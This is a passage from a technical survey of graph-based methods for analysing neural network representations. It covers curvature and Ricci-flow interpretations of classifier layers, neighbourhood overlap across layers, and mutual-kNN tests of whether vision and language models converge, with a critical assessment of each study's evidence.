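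Dorszewski and colleagues also fitted a linear transformation to each model's representations to bring the similarities between them closer to people's judgements, and then measured convexity again. Separately, they measured how fine-tuning for image classification changes convexity and agreement with those judgements. The table gives the average changes in the last layer, in percentage points.

| Change | Agreement with people | Graph convexity |
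|---|---|---|
| Transformation of pretrained models | +13.7 | +3.1 |
| Transformation of fine-tuned models | +14.1 | −2.5 |
| Fine-tuning of pretrained models | +0.6 | +26.9 |

They interpret the increase in the pretrained models as a sign of a causal link. Any such link is weak and depends on the model's training, since the same kind of transformation slightly lowered convexity in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning made every model's categories more convex, but agreement rose by 6.6 and 10 points in the two ViT models and fell by 7.4 and 6.4 points in the two data2vec models.

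## Curvature of the graph

Curvature assigns a number to each edge of a graph, high when the edge lies inside a tightly connected cluster and low when it bridges two clusters. Computing it requires no class labels. Two research groups have used it to argue that the layers of a trained classifier reshape data much as Ricci flow, a process from geometry, smooths a curved space.

### Curvature of an edge

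On a sphere, which has positive curvature, small discs around two nearby points are on average closer together than their centres. On a flat surface, which has zero curvature, the two distances are equal. On a saddle, which has negative curvature, the discs are on average farther apart than their centres.

Ollivier curvature makes the same comparison on a graph, with a node's neighbours in place of the disc. Spread one unit of sand evenly over the neighbours of $u$, and find the cheapest way to rearrange it into an even spread over the neighbours of $v$, where the cost is the amount of sand times the number of steps it travels. If $W_{uv}$ is this cost, known as the Wasserstein distance between the two spreads, and $d_{uv}$ is the number of steps on the shortest path from $u$ to $v$, the curvature is

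$$
\mathcal O_{uv}=\frac{d_{uv}-W_{uv}}{d_{uv}} .
$$

For two nodes that share an edge, $d_{uv}$ is 1, so the curvature is $1-W_{uv}$. *Geometric Evolution Graph Convolutional Networks* (2026) gives three examples. A single edge between two dense clusters has negative curvature, the edges of a square lattice have zero curvature, and the edges among seven nodes that are all joined to one another have positive curvature.

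Finding the cheapest rearrangement for every edge is slow. Augmented Forman curvature needs only the degrees and the number $t_{uv}$ of neighbours that $u$ and $v$ have in common:

$$
\mathcal{AF}_{uv}=4+3t_{uv}-\deg(u)-\deg(v) .
$$

Each common neighbour forms a triangle with the edge. The original Forman curvature leaves out the term $3t_{uv}$. The table gives all three for the six-point graph with $k=2$.

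| Edges | Common neighbours | Original Forman | Augmented Forman | Ollivier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2, 5-6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1-3, 2-3, 4-5, 4-6 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 3-4 (the bridge) | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.67 |

All three curvatures give the bridge the lowest value, but the original Forman curvature does so only because its endpoints, points 3 and 4, have the most neighbours. The original version gives every edge among the seven fully connected nodes a value of −8, which is lower than the bridge's value, while the augmented version gives these edges 7.

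### The curvature gap

To measure how clearly curvature separates edges within classes from edges between them, Hehl and colleagues use the curvature gap:

$$
\Delta=\frac{\text{mean curvature within classes}-\text{mean curvature between classes}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma_{\text{within}}^2+\sigma_{\text{between}}^2\right)}} ,
$$

where the $\sigma$s are the standard deviations of the two groups of edges. With augmented Forman curvature, the six-point graph has means of 2.33 and −2 and a denominator of 0.33, so the gap is 13. The gap is this large because the edges within classes are nearly identical and there is only one edge between classes.

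A few misplaced inputs can greatly reduce this statistic. Suppose point 2 belongs to class B, but the network places it among the points of class A. The graph is unchanged, but edges 1-2 and 2-3 now join points of different classes, although they lie inside a tight triangle and have curvatures of 3 and 2. The gap falls from 13 to 0.8.

Hehl and colleagues found the same effect in networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. The curvature gap collapsed in the last layers when they used all 1,000 test images, but rose steadily with depth when they removed the five misclassified images. The gap is also undefined once the classes separate completely, because no edges between them remain. Modularity has neither problem, and it rose with depth in these networks.

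Curvature can also change suddenly when the kNN graph does. When the gap between the classes in the toy layer passes 2, the bridge disappears and the curvature of edges 1-3 and 2-3 jumps from 2 to 3. Reddy makes this objection to the curvature studies, though he did not measure how much curvature changes under noise. He compared summaries of class connections instead, and the summary from a 20-nearest-neighbour graph changed four to seven times as much as the one from smooth weights on CIFAR-10, and 28 to 40 times as much on CIFAR-100.

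### Ricci flow

Ricci flow changes the distances in a curved space over time. If $g$ is the metric, the rule that assigns lengths in the space, and $\mathrm{Ric}(g)$ is its Ricci curvature, the flow is

$$
\frac{\partial g}{\partial t}=-2\,\mathrm{Ric}(g).
$$

Under Ricci flow, regions of positive curvature shrink and regions of negative curvature expand. Ni, Lin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Community Detection on Networks with Ricci Flow* that this evens out irregularities in curvature much as heat diffusion evens out temperature. Grigori Perelman used the flow to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces.

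Ricci flow has no single standard version for graphs. A common one repeatedly multiplies each edge's length by one minus its Ollivier curvature. If every edge of the six-point graph starts with length 1, a single step shortens edge 1-2 to 0.5 and edge 1-3 to 0.67, and stretches the bridge 3-4 to 1.67. After many steps the clusters are compact and far apart, which makes the flow useful for finding communities in networks.

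A trained classifier also brings members of a class together and moves different classes apart. Hehl and colleagues claim that the resemblance goes further, and that each layer tends to contract neighbourhoods that were highly curved in the previous layer and stretch those with low curvature.

### The local Ricci coefficient

To test this, they build a kNN graph at every layer and compute two numbers for each input $x$. One is $\mathcal O_\ell(x)$, the average Ollivier curvature of the edges at $x$ in layer $\ell$. The other is the average change in the distances from $x$ to its neighbours $N_\ell(x)$ at the next layer:

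$$
\eta_\ell(x)=\frac{1}{\deg_\ell(x)}\sum_{y\in N_\ell(x)}\bigl(d_{\ell+1}(x,y)-d_\ell(x,y)\bigr).
$$

The local Ricci coefficient of $x$ is the correlation between these two numbers across the layers. It is negative if the neighbours of $x$ spread out most after the layers where curvature around $x$ is low, as they would under Ricci flow.

Hehl and colleagues trained over 20,000 fully connected feedforward networks to distinguish two classes, each reaching at least 99% training accuracy. They used four synthetic datasets and five pairs of image classes. The main experiments used networks with 7, 10 or 15 layers of 15, 25 or 50 neurons, with 50 random starts for each combination of dataset and architecture. They set $k$ to 5% of the number of points. The table shows the average coefficient for the smallest and largest networks and the share of points with a negative coefficient.

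| Image classes | 7 layers of 15 neurons | 15 layers of 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 and 7 | −0.58 (89%) | −0.63 (95%) |
| Handwritten 6 and 9 | −0.51 (85%) | −0.61 (95%) |
| Sneakers and sandals | −0.43 (84%) | −0.54 (96%) |
| Shirts and dresses | −0.27 (73%) | −0.53 (95%) |
| Cars and planes (CIFAR-10) | −0.44 (88%) | −0.76 (98%) |

The synthetic data gave similar results. Changing $k$ to 3% or 7% made little difference, though the correlation weakened as $k$ rose towards 15%. As a baseline, Hehl and colleagues computed the coefficient in 100 untrained networks on each synthetic dataset. The averages lay between −0.04 and 0.04, so the negative values come from training.

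They suggest that larger networks have more points with negative coefficients because these networks adapt better to the geometry of the data. For deeper networks, noise could also explain the difference. Each coefficient is a correlation over six values in a 7-layer network and fourteen in a 15-layer network. Correlations over more values are less noisy, so fewer points would come out positive by chance even if the underlying correlation were the same. This wouldn't explain why wider networks of the same depth often had more negative points too.

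### What the coefficient can detect

The coefficient cannot detect contraction, because its distances are numbers of steps in an unweighted graph. Two neighbours are at distance 1, the smallest distance possible, so at the next layer they can only stay at that distance or move apart, and $\eta_\ell(x)$ is never negative. A negative coefficient therefore means only that neighbours spread out less when curvature is high.

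There is also a mechanical reason to expect this. If the edge 1-3 disappears from the six-point graph, points 1 and 3 are still two steps apart, because both are neighbours of point 2. If the bridge disappears, no path connects points 3 and 4. Losing an edge therefore disrupts paths much more at a bridge than in a tight cluster, whatever caused the loss. An untrained network does not fully control for this effect, because it may rewire the graph much less than a trained one. A better control would move the points at random until the graph changes as much as it does in the trained network.

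A shared trend with depth could also produce negative coefficients. In the networks for ones and sevens, the curvature of edges within classes rose from layer to layer. If the graph also changes less in later layers, almost every point will have rising curvature and falling $\eta$, even without a local link between the two.

Hehl and colleagues also define the layer Ricci coefficient, which avoids this problem. It correlates the same two numbers across the points of one layer instead of across the layers for one point. They use it mainly to choose a network's depth.

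Replacing Ollivier curvature with the augmented Forman version strengthened most of the correlations on image data, with the one for cars and planes reaching −0.91. Hehl and colleagues take the agreement between versions as a sign of robustness, but they note that the cheaper versions depend mainly on triangles. The result may therefore reflect how many neighbours two points share and have little to do with curvature.

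### When a layer preserves the graph

Their theorems instead concern which parts of a layer can change the kNN graph. A wide enough layer with random weights and no nonlinear activation function very probably leaves it unchanged (see the section on building graphs). For a stack of $L$ such layers, the condition on near-ties is stricter because each layer can distort distances a little. With 15 layers and $\epsilon=0.01$, every point's $(k+1)$-th nearest neighbour must be at least 16% farther away than its $k$-th, compared with 1% for one layer.

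A further theorem extends the result to training. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, where the output weights are fixed and the hidden weights are trained by gradient descent. If the layer is wide enough, the kNN graph of its values before the nonlinearity very probably stays the same as the graph of the inputs, however long training lasts. This is because each weight barely has to change for the output to become correct, so the trained weights still act like random ones.

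Hehl and colleagues then show that ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can change which of two points is closer to a third. Suppose $x=(-1,0)$, $y=(-3,0)$ and $z=(-1,1)$. Before ReLU, $x$ is closer to $z$ (distance 1) than to $y$ (distance 2). Afterwards, $x$ and $y$ are both at $(0,0)$ and $z$ is at $(0,1)$, so $x$ is now closer to $y$. By the theorem, for almost any three points, there is a distance-preserving linear map and a shift that make ReLU reverse the order of two distances in this way. It doesn't establish that training finds such a map, or that one map would work for many points at once.

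They conclude that nonlinearity plays a crucial role in reshaping the data. That follows for very wide networks, but the training theorem requires a width that grows with at least the sixth power of the number of training inputs. For 100 inputs, the sixth power is a trillion, while the networks in the experiments had at most 50 neurons per layer. In a layer that narrow, trained weights can stretch some directions and squash others, which changes the nearest neighbours even without ReLU.

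The theorem also fits poorly with the experiments. If the hidden weights barely move, the representations after ReLU barely move either, so training can change the graph only where distances are nearly tied. But the experiments found local coefficients that were near zero before training and clearly negative afterwards, a change that could hardly occur in the networks the theorem describes. Hehl and colleagues acknowledge that they have no equation for how the graph evolves in nonlinear networks.

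### When to stop training and how deep to go

During training, the average local coefficient fell sharply at first, then stopped falling or rose again once test accuracy had levelled off. Hehl and colleagues suspect that the network then begins to overfit individual examples, and they propose stopping training at that point. Like leave-one-out stopping, this criterion wouldn't need a validation set, and it wouldn't need labels either.

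The evidence is a set of curves averaged over 50 networks. Someone training a single network would see a noisier curve and might not recognise the turning point. If the coefficient turns when accuracy has levelled off, stopping there could save training time but wouldn't necessarily give a more accurate network. Showing that it does would require a direct comparison with ordinary early stopping, like the one Bonet and colleagues made for their rule.

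*A unified approach of detecting phase transition in time-varying complex networks* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.996 between a neural network's accuracy during training and an entropy computed from the Forman curvature of a graph whose nodes are the network's neurons. As with modularity, this correlation is weak evidence of a link because both quantities rise during training.

Hehl and colleagues use the layer Ricci coefficient to study network depth. The coefficient fell up to a certain layer and then rose, and the pattern was similar in networks of different depths. They interpret the turning point as the depth beyond which more layers bring no benefit. For handwritten ones and sevens, the turning point matched the depth with the highest average test accuracy. This is a weak test of their interpretation, because these digits are so easy to tell apart that accuracy can differ only slightly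 between depths.

The 2025 preprint presents both ideas as practical design principles. In the abstract of the version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Hehl and colleagues say only that their results "suggest connections" between the geometry and both training time and depth. This weaker claim is closer to what the experiments support.

### The earlier global test

Baptista, Barp and colleagues (2024) drew the comparison with Ricci flow in *Deep learning as Ricci flow*. For each layer, they add up the original Forman curvature of all edges in the kNN graph. They then correlate this total across layers with the change in the total distance between all pairs of points. They trained 1,512 networks with 5 or 11 hidden layers to separate two classes, using three synthetic datasets and four pairs of image classes.

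Of the 1,227 networks they analysed, 93% had a negative coefficient. As they acknowledge, this is expected by construction, because they tried 11 or 17 values of $k$ for each dataset and architecture and kept the one that gave the most negative result. The chosen $k$ ranged from 0.6% to 25% of the points. A network with five hidden layers provides only four values to correlate.

Hehl and colleagues also found that the global coefficient was negative 89% to 99% of the time in untrained ten-layer networks, depending on the dataset. The total Forman curvature equals four times the number of edges minus the sum of the squared degrees, so it is very low in a dense graph with many hubs. Distances in such a graph are already short and have more room to grow at the next layer. Low curvature therefore tends to precede expansion in any network.

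Baptista and colleagues also found that a more negative coefficient was associated with higher test accuracy after controlling for dataset, width and depth ($p=0.023$). With 1,227 networks, a p-value of this size means that the coefficient accounts for about 0.4% of the remaining variation in accuracy. That is far too little to help choose an architecture, although they suggest using the coefficient for model selection.

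Baptista and colleagues did not expect to find Ricci flow at the local level, because tangled classes may first have to unravel, and closely connected points may move apart while this happens. But they allowed that many pairs of points, though not all, might follow the flow. Hehl and colleagues report local behaviour resembling Ricci flow at most points, which is compatible with that position. Under an exact local flow, curvature would determine every change in distance, whereas a correlation of −0.6 leaves almost two thirds of the variance unexplained.

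### Comparing networks with people

Researchers can also apply Ricci flow to a graph themselves, without assuming that the network does anything similar. *Geometry matters* (Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues, 2025) does this to compare how people and a face-recognition network judge 100 computer-generated faces. In an online experiment, 2,710 people had picked the odd one out of three faces, shown either still or rotating. Torbati and colleagues used a version of VGG-Face trained to predict these choices. They joined each face to its five to ten nearest neighbours, ran 30 steps of the flow and measured distances along the stretched and shortened edges.

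For still faces, the resulting distances in the network and in the human judgements correlated at 0.63. For rotating faces the correlation was only 0.33, although the network predicted people's choices almost as well as it did for still faces. Euclidean distances gave a correlation of 0.54 for the rotating faces, and cosine distances gave 0.43. The human judgements contained a clear cluster of female faces that the network largely failed to reproduce.

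Torbati and colleagues conclude that their method is more sensitive than the usual ones. The missing cluster supports this, since the flow exaggerates clusters and should make such a difference stand out. But a noisier distance would also lower the correlation. Comparing two halves of the human data would show how high the correlation could be for rotating faces. The study also covers only one family of networks.

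### Explanation or redescription

The similarity to Ricci flow would help explain training only if it predicted more than that classifiers separate classes. Edges within a class usually lie in tight clusters, where curvature is high, and edges between classes are often bridges, where curvature is low. Any method that groups inputs by class will therefore stretch low-curvature edges more than high-curvature ones, and will resemble Ricci flow even if curvature plays no part in how it works.

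The handwritten digits were already well grouped by class at the input, so few edges joined ones to sevens. Those few edges can hardly explain why about nine in ten points had negative coefficients. The effect must also involve neighbours of the same class, though a shared trend with depth could still be the cause.

Bridges between clusters within a class would provide a sharper test. Suppose sevens with a crossbar and sevens without one form two clusters joined by a few edges. Ricci flow would stretch those edges, but telling sevens from ones does not require this, and a network trained only for that task might well merge the clusters. If its layers stretched the edges anyway, curvature would predict something that class separation does not. Training networks to follow the flow to different degrees and comparing their accuracy would test whether following it affects performance.

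The connection with Ricci flow is exact in one special case. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers networks whose output is a metric. Training changes this metric, and it follows from the equations of training that the change is Ricci flow if the network is infinitely wide, each point's update depends only on that point, and the loss is a particular function of curvature that Perelman introduced. For ordinary classifiers, the resemblance to Ricci flow has been observed but not yet derived. Their loss contains no curvature, and the flow that Hehl and colleagues describe runs from layer to layer, not from one training step to the next.

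## Comparing neighbours across layers and across networks

Counting how many nearest neighbours each input keeps from one layer to the next is a simpler way to follow data through a network than measuring curvature. The same count can compare two different networks, and researchers have used it to argue that image and language models increasingly represent the world in the same way.

### Neighbourhood overlap

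Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, define the neighbourhood overlap of layers $l$ and $m$ as

$$
\chi^{l,m}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal N^{l}_k(i)\cap\mathcal N^{m}_k(i)|}{k},
$$

where $\mathcal N^{l}_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in layer $l$. The overlap is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both layers and 0 if no input keeps any. To compare a layer with the true labels, they replace the second set with all the inputs in the same class as $i$. The result is the average share of an input's neighbours that belong to its own class.

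In the six-point example with $k=2$, points 1, 2, 5 and 6 each have both nearest neighbours in their own class. Points 3 and 4 each have one neighbour from their own class and one from the other. The overlap with the labels is $(4\cdot 1+2\cdot\tfrac12)/6=5/6$, or 0.83. With shuffled labels we would expect 2/5, because two of the other five points share a given point's class.

Suppose the next layer widens the gap between the classes to 3. Points 3 and 4 now have both neighbours in their own class instead of one in each, so the overlap with the labels rises to 1. The overlap between the two layers is 5/6, because points 3 and 4 each keep one of their two neighbours and the other points keep both.

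### A late change in ImageNet networks

Doimo and colleagues fed 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes, to a 152-layer ResNet and set $k=30$. The overlap with the labels stayed close to zero for most of the network and was only 0.10 at layer 142. Most of the increase took place over the next nine layers. Doimo's later thesis gives an overlap of about 0.2 at layer 145, 0.5 at layer 148, 0.7 at layer 151 and 0.83 at the output.

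The first layer replaced about 80% of the neighbours. From then until layer 142, neighbours changed slowly. Successive layers shared about 95% of them, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half. At layer 142, the overlap between successive layers dropped to 55%.

The thesis reports a similar late rise in ten convolutional networks. The rise tended to be sharper and closer to the output in deeper networks. A vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches that exchange information in every block, changed more gradually. Its overlap with the labels was about 0.4 halfway through its 24 blocks and 0.75 at the end.

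How sharply the overlap changes also depends on the data. Doimo and colleagues trained the same ResNet design on handwritten digits, where the overlap was already 0.78 at the input, and on CIFAR-10, where it rose gradually from about layer 34. They attribute the abrupt change on ImageNet to the difficulty of the task. Their ImageNet measurements use training images, which a network may cluster more tightly than new ones.

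### Where classes form

The late rise shows in which layers images of the same class become each other's nearest neighbours, but earlier layers may already contain information about classes.

An overlap of 0.10 is far above chance. At layer 142, an image shares its class with three of its 30 neighbours on average. If the representations were unrelated to the labels, it would share its class with about 0.3% of them, or 0.1 neighbours. But most images still had almost no neighbours from their own class, while a minority had many.

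Doimo also trained linear classifiers on the activations at different depths. The classifiers' accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost linearly with depth, with no jump at layer 142. A linear classifier can use a few informative directions and ignore the rest, but Euclidean distance includes every direction. If backgrounds vary more than the features that distinguish the classes, pictures with similar backgrounds will be neighbours even where a linear classifier could separate their classes.

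Broad categories form in earlier layers than single classes. Doimo and colleagues looked for regions where the representations are densely packed and found two large groups from layer 97 onwards, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts. After layer 142 these split into smaller groups, such as insects, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles, and then into single classes. The overlap with the 300 labels misses the earlier, broader groups because it counts two breeds of dog as different classes, just as it does a dog and a ship.

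Hubs are another reason for the low overlap in the early layers. At layer 34, one image was on the neighbour lists of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. This is much stronger hubness than Tětková and colleagues found in representations with 768 coordinates. The most frequent hubs were simple pictures, such as a dot or blob on a plain background. Lists filled with the same few pictures carry little information about individual images.

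A popular alternative to neighbourhood overlap gives a smoother picture. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the inner products between every two inputs. If $K$ and $K'$ are the matrices of these inner products in two layers, after subtracting the mean activations, then

$$
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}'^2}} .
$$

When Doimo and colleagues compared each layer of the ResNet with the output, linear CKA rose steadily from the early layers. Linear CKA uses all pairs of images, including distant ones, so it can register the split between animals and artefacts. When they replaced its inner products with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which ignores all but the closest pairs, CKA showed the same late jump as neighbourhood overlap. Linear CKA and neighbourhood overlap therefore differ mainly in the scale at which they compare representations.

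### Mutual kNN and the Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they liken to Plato's ideal forms. Their central evidence is that the larger vision and language models get, the more similarly they measure the distance between data points.

To compare such different models, Huh and colleagues use mutual kNN, the neighbourhood overlap between layers of two different networks. The networks can receive different inputs, as long as the inputs come in pairs. They used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and set $k=10$. For each pair, mutual kNN compares the ten pictures nearest to its picture with the ten captions nearest to its caption. They computed the score for every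 combination of a vision layer and a language layer and kept the highest.

The scores are low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, which means the two models share an average of 1.35 of an item's ten neighbours. The case for convergence depends more on the scores rising as language models improve than on how high they are.

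### Chance levels and the search over layers

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, first work out what score to expect from unrelated networks. Each item has $n-1$ possible neighbours, and the second network lists $k$ of them. If its list is unrelated to the first network's, each of the first network's neighbours has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being on it. The expected overlap is therefore

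$$
\frac{k}{n-1},
$$

which is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, in the Platonic experiment. A score of 0.135 is about 14 times as high.

This chance level doesn't depend on the width of the networks, but CKA's does. Two layers of width $d$ have $d^2$ correlations between their neurons. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, which are above zero in a finite sample even if the layers are unrelated. For independent standard normal activations and $n$ inputs, the expected CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs and a width of 4,096, that is 0.8. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but CKA can still be higher for wider networks that are no more similar.

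Searching for the best pair of layers adds to the problem. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 possible pairs, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by permutation. They shuffle the items in one network, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the entire analysis, including the search over layers. Many such shuffles give the distribution of the best score for unrelated items. If $\tau$ is roughly the value that 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

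$$
s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).
$$

For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while a mutual kNN of 0.135 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.12.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision and a language model, using the original 1,024 items. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's performance fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after, while mutual kNN's stayed near 0.85. CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distances between close items, showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

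A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not negligible, and the calibration itself may have lowered it too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, note that the threshold for CKA depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which are those whose activations spread over many directions. These need not be the layers where the two networks match best, so the threshold can be higher for a larger model for reasons unrelated to how well the networks match. In the first LLaMA family, which has only four sizes, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction, both in the middle of the language models and at their last layer, so it is not certain that the global trend is lost.

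Permutation also fails to correct for one possible source of spurious agreement in mutual kNN. Suppose a few plain pictures are hubs in the vision model and their captions are hubs in the language model. They will appear on many neighbour lists in both, which raises the overlap even if the models disagree about everything else. Shuffling removes this extra overlap from the baseline along with any real agreement, so the calibrated score still includes it. A stricter baseline would use random neighbour lists in which each item appears as often as it does in the real ones.

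### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In a collection of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because the collection contains nothing closer. Two models can then agree on the neighbour without representing cars in the same way. Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items as queries and searching for their neighbours in two larger collections, one of a million Wikipedia items and one of 15 million web items.

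| Items searched | Overlap at $k=1$ | Overlap at $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

With more pictures to choose from, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make of car. Both are good choices, but they are different items. Many of the matches that remained in the large collections were near-duplicates that the filtering had missed.

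With a million items and $k=10$, better language models also no longer had a higher overlap with DINOv2. When Koepke and colleagues instead kept $k$ at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed about as high as in the small collection, and better language models again had a higher overlap.

Part of the fall is an effect of scale. Shi and colleagues prove that the loss of overlap depends on how many items cross the boundary between neighbours and non-neighbours when we switch models. Adding items at a fixed $k$ moves this boundary closer to the query, so the score compares the models over shorter distances. Treating 0.135 and 0.008 as measurements of the same thing is therefore misleading.

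But scale alone can't explain the result, because Koepke and colleagues also tested pairs of models of the same kind. In the large collections, overlaps stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and for DINOv2 paired with the image half of CLIP. The two OpenLLaMA models are closely related, which makes that comparison lenient, but DINOv2 and CLIP had different training objectives. Image and language models therefore do seem to represent fine distinctions differently.

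This may be because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues therefore used a language model to help write longer captions for ImageNet pictures. Agreement between vision and language models increased with caption length, but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, the correlation between a vision model's pairwise distances and a language model's was still only 51% to 58% of the correlation between two vision models.

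They also checked whether the original trend holds for newer language models by extending the trend line from the 2024 models to recent ones, testing 55 models in total. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the recent models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than the average overlap of those models did. On two older measures of language ability, the trend partly continued. Every comparison used DINOv2 as the vision model, so it may have limited the overlap, although the overlap levelled off with all four DINOv2 sizes.

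### Shared relations and shared distances

Mutual kNN compares lists of neighbours, while CKA compares numerical similarities over the whole collection, so they differ in both scale and the kind of information they use. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances and versions of both measures that include them.

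You et al. measure global agreement between two networks by comparing their minimum spanning trees. Each tree is the set of $n-1$ edges that connects all $n$ items with the smallest total length, and the score is the fraction of edges the two trees share. For the same 204 pairs of models and 1,024 items, the score was above chance in every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with mutual kNN was 0.968. You et al. conclude that agreement extends to global structure, contrary to the Aristotelian hypothesis.

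The near-perfect correlation arises because every minimum spanning tree contains the edge from each point to its nearest neighbour, which is the shortest way to connect that point to the rest. In the six-point example, the tree is the chain 1-2-3-4-5-6, and every edge except 3-4 joins a point to a nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such edges make up about 88% of the shared edges in pairs of vision and language models. The remaining shared edges were more numerous than expected by chance but showed no established trend with model size. The tree results are therefore mostly another measurement of local agreement.

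To bring in distances, You and colleagues give each shared edge a weight between 0 and 1. After putting the distances in both networks on a common scale, they compute

$$
w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right),
$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the lengths of the edge in the two networks. Here $\tau$ is not the permutation threshold but a tolerance, and a smaller value penalises differences more. The table shows the weight of an edge whose two lengths differ by 10%, and how much of the original score remained on average.

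| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall to under 6% is less dramatic than it sounds because the last row requires almost identical distances. The first two rows are what we would see if the two lengths typically differed by between 10% and 20%, which is fairly close agreement for such different kinds of models. You and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks. They put more weight on the finding that, with a strict tolerance, larger models no longer agreed much more than smaller ones.

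This result supports the view that relations converge more than distances do, though noise may contribute to it. With a strict tolerance, a few edges that happen to have nearly equal lengths determine the score. At the strictest setting, 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still agreed significantly on neighbours but only 40.2% on trees. Noise could also explain this difference between the two scales, because the tree has only 1,023 edges to test, while the neighbour lists have 10,240 entries.

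### Where the tests agree and conflict

On the original 1,024 items, all three 2026 tests found that vision and language models share many more neighbours than expected by chance, and that the overlap rises with the language model's ability or size. All three also found much weaker agreement when they required close matches in fine detail or distance.

Gröger and colleagues describe the shared structure as local and Koepke and colleagues describe it as coarse, but the two descriptions are compatible. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are local relative to the whole collection, but the collection is a small sample of Wikipedia, so agreement on those neighbours may mean only that both models place cars near other vehicles.

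The disagreement about global structure is more substantial. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that it converges, while You and colleagues claim to have found convergence. Koepke and colleagues report that on ImageNet, the calibrated CKA between vision and language models reached 83% to 92% of the level between vision models. This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding about the trend, because models can share a broad layout without sharing more of it as they improve. Whether global structure converges remains open, given the problems with calibrating CKA and with spanning trees.

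### Neighbours and behaviour

Even when two models have similar neighbours, neither model's behaviour necessarily follows from them. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked eight language models to pick, from 16 nouns, the two closest in meaning to a given noun. Nouns that led to similar choices counted as neighbours in behaviour. With a vocabulary of 5,000 nouns, the overlap between these neighbours and those in the model's activations was 0.20 at $k=5$ and 0.29 at $k=200$.

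The activations had much more in common with those of other models than with the model's own choices. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged the similarities between words over the seven other models, and the overlap with this consensus was 0.51 to 0.56. The comparison favours the consensus, because it averages continuous similarities over many layers, while the behavioural neighbours come from a limited number of discrete choices. Still, the choices contained some information specific to the model. Using behavioural similarities as an additional predictor of how close two unseen words are in a model's activations raised the explained variance from 56.9% to 58.7%. They note that their evidence is correlational, and suggest changing the activations to see whether the choices change as predicted.

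### Training a network to copy a graph

Lassance and colleagues intervened on the graph during training. They used knowledge distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns partly by imitating a larger trained network, the teacher. Since the size of a graph doesn't depend on layer width, the student can imitate the teacher's graph even if its own layers are narrower. Lassance and colleagues train it to minimise

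$$
\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\bigl\|\hat A_{\text{teacher}}-\hat A_{\text{student}}\bigr\|_F .
$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of the two normalised adjacency matrices, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The graphs come from corresponding layers, and the loss can include several such pairs of layers.

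They compared this with an earlier method that copies the distances between images. Copying distances can give too much influence to one image that is far from all the others, and normalising the graph is meant to prevent this. The students were about 27% of the teacher's size.

| Network | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 7.27% |
| Student trained alone | 10.34% |
| Student copying distances | 10.05% |
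| Student copying the graph | 9.71% |

Copying the graph closed about a fifth of the gap in error rate between student and teacher, while copying distances closed about a tenth. On the 10,000 test images, copying the graph prevented 63 errors and copying distances prevented 29. Lassance and colleagues report one error rate per method, with no measure of spread. Two training runs of the same network can differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, so the advantage of graphs over distances is less certain than it appears from the table.

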